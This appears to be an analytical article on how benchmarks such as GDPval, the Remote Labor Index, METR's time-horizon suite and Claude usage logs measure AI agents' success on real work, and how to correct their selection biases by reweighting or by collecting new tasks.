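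Work that loses to an expert's can still be acceptable. OpenAI had other experts rate a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost. They considered about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and judged another 23% to be better than the human's, which leaves about half as acceptable but weaker. If acceptable work counted as a success, GPT-5's success rate would roughly double, from 39% to about 82% (39% plus 71% of the other 61%). Counting it this way could also change how success varies with task length, if losing work on long tasks was more often unusable.

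Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on shorter prompts, cut to an average of 42% of their original length by removing hints such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval's full instructions therefore probably make its win rates higher than models would achieve on the same work in an office.

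### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer work. The researchers asked 358 experienced Upwork freelancers to sell them past projects and bought 550, at an average of $41 each. They added some from the wider web with their makers' permission. After checks and exclusions, 240 remained. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, run the benchmark.

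The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and some took more than 100. Mazeika and colleagues found that these times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs. One client wanted a 3D model of her ring with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Most of the projects involve design, 3D modelling, architecture, audio or video, and a smaller share involve data analysis, writing or web applications.

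The mix of projects reflects what freelancers sell and what evaluators can check. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work with a client or a team, and search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. They also left out back-end software development because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. METR's suite consists largely of similar software work, which code can test and agents do well. The two benchmarks therefore leave out nearly opposite kinds of computer work because they score results differently.

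Like SWE-Lancer, the index contains work that a client had already defined for an outside contractor. Scale AI says it chose freelance work partly because each project is complete and self-contained, with a clear brief and a price. The freelancers supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers went back to them when something was missing. A freelancer starting the real job may have had to ask the client for the same information.

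Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly all the AI's work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for newer models from mid-2026.

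| Agent | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Part of the rise comes from better set-ups. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent could spend up to $30 on a project at launch. In 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. How much of the sixfold increase comes from the models alone is unknown.

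Models newer than Fable 5 have also struggled with complete pieces of work. Epoch AI collected tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, with credit for meeting parts of a rubric. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others against the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and none met it.

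### Why length doesn't predict success on the index

The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken freelancers, and found that the newest models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It concluded that time horizons don't suit the index and reports only the success rate.

The small number of successes can't explain why success doesn't fall steeply as projects get longer. Suppose Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects of the median length, 11.5 hours. With METR's typical slope, it would succeed on about 58% of projects a tenth as long and 2.5% of those ten times as long. A drop that large should be easy to see even with only 38 successes. A gentle slope, such as the one on O*NET tasks in the MIT study, could easily be missed.

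The center's explanation is that the kind of work matters more than its length. A professional can quickly transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, but current models can't do either. Digital art and code can take a person hours, while models finish them in minutes. Mixing trades like these flattens the curve of success against length, just as mixing jobs with very different horizons does. Success might still fall with length within a single trade, such as audio editing, but 240 projects across 23 categories is only about ten per category, too few to tell.

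Long design projects may also have few steps that depend on earlier ones, as the long O*NET tasks seem to. Drawing 20 similar icons takes longer than drawing two, but a mistake in one doesn't ruin the rest.

Evaluators might also judge long projects too generously, as the MIT study's raters may have done. The project evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement, with a limit of 20, while GDPval's experts took over an hour on work that was usually shorter. But at launch, most AI work failed for obvious reasons. Nearly half was of poor quality, more than a third was incomplete, and some files were empty or corrupted. Hurried judging is a more serious problem now that models produce work that looks finished.

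In one project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would miss the 3D model's flaws.

The center also built an automated judge and set its pass mark so that four earlier models passed at about the same 3% rate as they had with human graders. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times the human rates. GPT-5.5's pass rate was about six times that of the earlier models under the automated judge, but only about twice as high under human graders. A grading method that works for one generation of models can therefore exaggerate the improvement of the next, even when the tasks stay the same.

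OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as people use AI, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Most projects in the index with a known date are from the five years before its release. If clients now do the simplest jobs with a chatbot, the jobs they still post will be harder for AI than the ones in the index.

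### What people send to Claude

Benchmark designers can avoid choosing tasks by studying what people already use AI for. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed one million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and one million requests made through Anthropic's API, which companies use to connect their own software to Claude. Both samples came from one week in November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

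For each transcript, Claude estimated how long a person would need to do the task alone and whether the AI had succeeded. Researchers compared Claude's answers with human ratings on a small set of transcripts and found Claude's answers accurate in direction but not exact. Appel and colleagues then averaged the results for each O*NET task and plotted success against time.

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
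| Average time a person would need | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at 50% success on the fitted line | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

The 19-hour figure comes from extrapolating a straight line. The API figure seems close to METR's results, since Appel and colleagues give horizons on METR's suite of about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five hours for Opus 4.5. But the API curve is flatter. API success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, whereas a curve with METR's typical slope and a 3.5-hour horizon would fall from 84% at half an hour to 36% at seven hours.

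The task length at which success crosses 50% also depends on how the requests are weighted. API requests would take a person 1.7 hours on average, and 49% of them succeed, although the fitted line implies more than 50% at that length. This is probably because the plot gives rare and common kinds of task equal weight. A line fitted to the same data with each request weighted equally, on a linear scale of hours, would pass through the averages and cross 50% just below 1.7 hours, half the published figure.

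Averaging by O*NET task also hides some differences in length. Appel and colleagues note that "debugging" could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking a whole codebase. Both kinds of request go into the same average, so the plot can't show whether Claude does worse on the longer ones.

### Choosing what to ask for, and asking in steps

These logs contain only tasks that users thought Claude might be able to do. Appel and colleagues warn that if users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the logged success rate will be higher than Claude's success rate on all the tasks they could have given it.

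Users' choice of which tasks to send can flatten the curve as well as raise it, because long tasks take more trouble to set up, which gives users more reason to be selective. Suppose Claude could complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 30% of ten-hour tasks, and users sent all the tasks it could do, plus half of the one-hour tasks and a fifth of the ten-hour tasks it couldn't. The success rate in the logs would be 89% for one-hour tasks and 68% for ten-hour tasks, so a true drop of 50 points would appear as a drop of 21.

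Users also break up long jobs. On Claude.ai, they can read the first part of an answer, correct it and ask for the next, and Appel and colleagues think this may explain why success there falls so slowly. For example, suppose a ten-hour job consists of ten steps, and Claude gets each one right 80% of the time. If it works through all ten without help, it finishes the job correctly 11% of the time. If a user checks each step and asks for one more attempt when it is wrong, each step succeeds 96% of the time, and the whole job 66% of the time. (Both figures assume that the attempts are independent.)

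The 66% comes from a person and a model working together, whereas METR measures agents that work alone. The two figures would therefore differ even if the tasks were identical. By Claude's estimate, the user spends only about 15 minutes on the average Claude.ai task, but that time comes at the points where a mistake would otherwise spread.

API customers select tasks differently, building software around requests that they expect to automate. The logs record each request and its answer separately, even when the request is one step in a much longer job. If Claude rates the step as a success and the job later fails, the logs contain a success on a short task and no record of the failure.

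The success ratings are also uncertain because Claude sees the conversation, but usually not whether the code ran the next day or a client accepted the report. Long tasks leave more room for faults that don't show in a transcript, which would flatten the curve further. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index rated new models far too highly. It judged different work by a different method, but its errors are still a reason for caution about a model's ratings of success.

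Usage data are also hard to compare over time because the users change. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) applied the same framework to a week in February 2026. Between the two samples, personal use rose from 35% to 42% as casual users signed up, some after a Super Bowl advertising campaign, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Success rises if people send easier requests, even if the model hasn't improved. It can also stay flat when the model improves if people respond by sending harder requests, as Appel and colleagues expect some to do.

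Of these sources, only logs include work that nobody would have thought to put in a benchmark, but they are a poor sample of paid work. Only 46% of the Claude.ai conversations were for work. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of those conversations and about half of the API requests. The table shows each source's expected bias as a measure of AI working alone on ordinary computer-based jobs.

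| Source | Who chooses the tasks | Success as tasks get longer | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | A client picks issues that suit outsiders | No relation to price | Success too high because jobs need little context, but too low where agents lacked comments and images; curve too flat |
| GDPval | Experts in high-wage computer occupations write up past work | Falls steadily (2025 models) | Success too high, because the instructions supply the context |
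| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers sell finished projects, and researchers keep those they can judge in a browser | Flat or slightly rising | Success too low for office and software work, because design and media dominate; too high for work with clients |
| Claude usage logs | Users send what they expect to work | Falls slowly | Success too high and curve too flat, because users select tasks and correct mistakes |

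## Correcting for an unrepresentative suite

None of these sources gives an unbiased sample of paid work, so evaluators must either correct for the bias or collect better tasks. To correct for it, they can give more weight to tasks from underrepresented kinds of work, just as pollsters give more weight to each young respondent's answers when a sample contains too few young people.

### Reweighting

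Reweighting makes a suite's mix of tasks match the target population's. Each task gets the weight

weight = share of its kind in real work ÷ share of its kind in the suite

Suppose a suite has 90 clean tasks and 10 messy ones, and half of real work is messy. Each messy task gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clean task gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If an agent succeeds on 70% of the clean tasks and 50% of the messy ones, its raw score is 68% and its reweighted score is 60%, which is its success rate on the real mix.

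The price is precision, because the result now depends heavily on ten tasks. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of evenly weighted tasks that would give equally precise results:

(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 100² ÷ (10 × 25 + 90 × 0.31) ≈ 36

Margins of error grow with the square root of the factor by which the effective sample size shrinks, so here they become about 1.7 times wider. Kwa used the same rule in his reply to abstractapplic, estimating that keeping only 32 of METR's 170 tasks would make the error bars about 2.3 times wider from the smaller sample alone. Adding clean tasks to the example hardly helps, because with only ten messy tasks the effective sample size stays below 40 even with thousands of clean ones. Adding 25 messy tasks would bring it back to about 100.

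A time horizon is harder to reweight than an overall score, because the mix of tasks has to be right at every task length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in METR's 2025 data. If only one of them were messy and half of real work at that length were messy, that task would carry half the weight, and the 14 tasks would be as informative as fewer than four equally weighted ones.

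Evaluators also need to know how common each kind of task is in real work. They have rough figures for occupations, such as the employment shares that Wang and colleagues used, but METR's suite has almost no tasks outside computing that they could weight more heavily. They have messiness scores for METR's tasks, but nobody has measured how messy ordinary work is.

Another option is to add messiness to METR's formula and calculate an agent's success at the messiness of real work. This needs the same missing figure, and the formula would have to extrapolate for work that scores above 8. The data may also not support a more complex formula. When METR tested different curves in March on families of tasks held out from the fit, a single slope shared by all models predicted success better than a separate slope for each. METR did not try modelling difficulty separately from human time, but thought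 more complex models were unlikely to move horizons outside its existing error bars.

### Work that has no tasks in the suite

If a kind of work has no tasks in the suite, its share of the suite is zero and its weight is undefined, so an evaluator can only calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose half of real work has no counterpart in the suite and an agent succeeds on 70% of the rest. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 35%, if it fails at everything in the missing half, to 85%, if it succeeds at everything there.

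The table extends this to other shares of missing work. The last column assumes that the agent has a two-hour horizon on the work the suite covers, with β = 0.86, and that the missing share is the same at every task length.

| Real work missing from the suite | Overall success, if 70% on the rest | 50% horizon, if two hours on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63–73% | 1.5 to 2.6 hours |
| 20% | 56–76% | 1.1 to 3.6 hours |
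| 40% | 42–82% | 18 minutes to 13 hours |
| 50% | 35–85% | any length |

Once half the work is missing from the suite, its results put no limits on the horizon. The agent's overall success rate can't reach 50% even on the shortest tasks if it fails all the missing work, and never drops below 50% if it completes all of it.

The share of work that the suite leaves out is much larger when the target is all occupations. Even if METR's suite perfectly represented all computer and mathematical jobs (7.6% of US employment), an agent that succeeded on 70% of it could have a success rate anywhere from 5% to 98% across all jobs.

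Adding more tasks of the kinds already in the suite doesn't narrow these ranges, but an assumption about the missing work can. If agents do no better on that work than on the work the suite covers, the upper limit in the 50% row falls from 85% to 70%. This assumption seems reasonable for work that needs a human judge or a mouse, on which agents have done worse. It is less safe for repetitive office work, which METR's rules about long tasks also exclude.

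Testing an agent on a small sample of tasks from the missing half is more reliable than assuming its success rate there. If it succeeds on 20 of 50, the estimate for all work is 55%, with a sampling error from those 50 tasks of about seven points either way. This narrows the range from 50 points to about 14.

### What METR already adjusts

METR already gives tasks from large families less weight, but it bases the weights on the number of versions of a task, not on how much paid work resembles it. Dropping these weights changes horizons by less than 10%, according to METR's March analysis.

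The suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale. As one of several checks, Kwa and colleagues also adjusted the suite to other mixes of task length, and they report that their results largely held up. This is unsurprising, since a horizon largely corrects for the mix of lengths. Neither adjustment changes the mix of clean and messy work, or of software and other work, among tasks of the same length.

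In January, after enlarging the suite, METR wrote that the process had highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. Reweighting the suite requires that definition.

### Turning finished work into tasks

New tasks would fix the problem directly, but they are expensive. At the base price METR offered contributors, 100 eight-hour tasks from a field that pays $100 an hour would cost $240,000, not including the cost of timing people on them. A random sample of 100 tasks gives a success rate to within about ten percentage points, and a suite needs a sample that size at each of several task lengths.

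Some of the researchers who argued in 2026 that suites contain too few fuzzy tasks proposed creating such tasks from work that engineers are already doing. The engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down the broad aim before starting a job, then saves the solution after finishing. An AI model expands the aim into instructions that an agent can follow and drafts criteria that a second model can use to judge the result. The engineer checks both. An agent then attempts the job from the saved starting point, and either the second model or the engineer judges whether its work could have replaced the engineer's own.

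The researchers expect this judgement to take less than 5% of the time needed to do the job and prepare the task. Following a rough target from Kwa, they also suggest that all the grading of a task over its lifetime should take about as much effort as timing a person on it. At 5% per grading, that allows 20 gradings, far fewer than the 128 or so attempts per task in METR's 2025 paper.

For jobs lasting several hours, judging an attempt in 5% of the time the job takes looks achievable. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each attempt at their own issues, which had taken them an average of 48 minutes to fix, so judging took about 7% as long. One four-hour issue raises the 48-minute average a lot, and the share was probably much higher for the five-minute issues. GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison on tasks with a median length of five hours, or at least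 a fifth as long. They had not done those tasks themselves, so the difference fits the idea that the person who did the work can judge it fastest.

The researchers describe experimenting with the method but give no results. Its volunteers will tend to be engineers who are comfortable with AI tools and whose employers let them take part. They must also decide to record a job before starting it, which is easy to forget and unlikely during an emergency. Abandoned jobs produce no solution to compare with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* similarly argues that a tool for fixing failing tests needs a sample of real failures that includes the hard and unresolved ones. Evaluators could reduce this selection bias by asking engineers at random moments to record whatever they start next, but engineers could still decline, just as developers in METR's second trial held back tasks.

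Another problem is that the model writes the expanded instructions after the job is finished, so they may mention a file or a constraint that took the engineer an hour to discover. Like GDPval's full prompts, they probably make the agent's success rate too high, and they remove some of the vagueness that the method was meant to capture. The researchers expect that the method will still be unable to capture the fuzziest work, such as strategy documents and exploratory research.

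The recorded time also isn't directly comparable to the task lengths in METR's suite, because the engineer already knows the code, unlike METR's baseliners. Success rates on the new tasks would therefore form a separate curve and couldn't simply extend METR's trend.

Most professional code is confidential, so outsiders could not inspect many of the tasks. But secrecy also keeps models from training on them.

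Finally, 20 gradings per task are not many, so evaluators will want to use model judges, which can be far too lenient, as they were on the Remote Labor Index. In a podcast by Epoch AI, its head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, was more optimistic about scoring by code or by people than about the "tempting" middle ground of relying on an AI model's qualitative judgement. His colleague Tom Adamczewski wants researchers to work out how to use model judges well. He also thinks human grading could be affordable for very small benchmarks, where a single run may already cost tens of thousands of dollars.

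### Harvesting tasks from assistant logs

Companies can build benchmark tasks from records of their developers' conversations with coding assistants instead of asking for volunteers. *REAP (2026)* describes a pipeline that did this for one company's shared codebase. It reduced tens of thousands of candidate code changes to hundreds of tasks, keeping roughly one in a hundred. No category of work makes up more than a quarter of the tasks, whereas bug fixes dominate benchmarks built from public issues.

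The pipeline used only conversations in which the developer wrote a single prompt and the assistant changed the code without further feedback. This rule probably selects mostly tasks that are easy to describe in one prompt.

In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with longer conversations, in which requirements change and one piece of work can spread over several sessions. Their system compares the conversations with the history of code changes, discards unrelated sessions, and groups the rest into episodes with one goal each. They built an open benchmark of 242 tasks from 61 public codebases, and another from a company's private logs.

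Longer conversations with coding agents look quite different from benchmark tasks. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions from software engineers using agents in JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages. In those, people also asked questions about the code, planned, requested reviews and reorganised code, and they switched between these activities.

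Slinko and colleagues then reshaped existing benchmark tasks to match. They split each prompt into steps, added questions with checkable answers about the code, and kept the original tests. In a pilot on 700 tasks, working in several steps roughly doubled the agent's cost but caused no stable change in its success rate. This suggests that the form of the conversation matters less for success than the choice of task. But the agent still had to pass the tests for the original issue, so the pilot doesn't measure how well it would plan or review code when that is the whole job.

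Logs are a well-defined sampling frame, but only for work that developers gave to an assistant. According to the survey *Work Agents (2026)*, tasks built from real requests preserve real work materials, but their coverage depends on the data source and filtering.

### Suites built from a defined list

In a probability sample, every item in the sampling frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a one-in-50 chance represents 50 items. Several 2026 suites start from a defined list of work, but none of those described here draws a probability sample from it.

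*JobBench (2026)* comes fairly close. It starts from Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated whether they would want an AI agent to take over each O*NET duty of their occupation. It selects 35 occupations whose workers favored automation on average, and turns the duties into tasks with cluttered reference files. The frame and the selection rule are both explicit, which is not true of METR's suite. But the other occupations had no chance of selection, so weighting can't make the results representative of them. If workers mostly want to hand over tedious, repetitive duties, and agents are good at those, JobBench scores will be higher than scores on those occupations' work in general.

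*OccuBench* covers a wide range of professional scenarios but selects for difficulty. It excludes task instances that agents always solved and those they never solved. For each remaining task, it includes only the version with the lowest success rate.

Publishing the number of discarded tasks would take little effort and would partly correct for an unrepresentative suite. Suppose designers draft 100 tasks, drop 20 that agents always solve and 15 that they never solve, and report 40% success on the other 65. The success rate over all 100 drafts is 46%. If the 15 unsolved tasks were faulty and not just hard, they should be excluded, which raises the rate to 54%.

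GDPval allows a better correction because it has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so anyone with the occupation-level scores can reweight them by employment or wages. Reweighting corrects the mix of occupations but not any bias in which past projects the experts chose to write up.

Designers can also describe a suite's limits more precisely without changing its tasks. Hua and colleagues propose a one-page record of the work activity a task represents, the conditions under which the agent works, the product the work requires, and the part of that product the score checks. Comparing the last two shows which parts of the required product the score leaves unchecked. In their software example, adding one test that compares the uploaded records with the original file caught altered data that had passed all six existing tests.

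### Recording more than length

Each of these methods still sorts tasks by how long they take a person, and that is becoming harder to measure. In Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuild existing programs from their documentation without seeing the code. Adamczewski, who developed it, guesses that the hardest task agents had definitely solved would take an unaided engineer several weeks, but calls the guess "extremely speculative". METR also found in its second trial that developers are increasingly reluctant to work without AI.

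The proposal to record engineers' work therefore also includes recording several features of each task, such as the cost of the labour, the calendar time, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information a person had to give an AI while they worked on it together. Evaluators could then check which features predict success and look for patterns in the tasks that remain unexpectedly hard. If fuzzy two-hour tasks turned out harder than clean ones, for example, they would know to collect more fuzzy ones. But people have a rough sense of how long work takes and no such sense of a task described by eight numbers, so it is hard to tell whether a sample looks like real work.

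As a single headline measure, the researchers prefer the combined cost of human and AI labour:

cost = hours worked × hourly pay + spending on AI

If an engineer paid $100 an hour finishes a task in three hours with $40 of AI use, the task costs $340. Measuring tasks by cost would let the people setting the human baseline work with agents as they normally do and share long tasks, and it would count an expert's hour for more than a beginner's.

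Cost has its own problem because it changes even when the task stays the same. A year later, the same engineer might need only one hour and $60 of AI use, or $160 in total. An agent that could do $340 tasks in both years would have improved a great deal, because $340 tasks would be harder in the second year, but its score in dollars would be the same. The researchers suggest grouping tasks by the quarter in which people did them and keeping the groups separate. It is also unclear how well cost would predict success, since the prices of SWE-Lancer jobs did not predict it.

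Kwa and colleagues planned a different cost measure, which combines an agent's success rate with its running costs and the time people spend checking its work. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and a maintainer paid $100 an hour spends 3.5 minutes reviewing it, for a total of about $7.80. If the agent fails, the maintainer does the job by hand. The agent then saves money on an issue that would take the maintainer 20 minutes if it succeeds more than 23% of the time, but on a five-minute issue it has to succeed 94% of the time.
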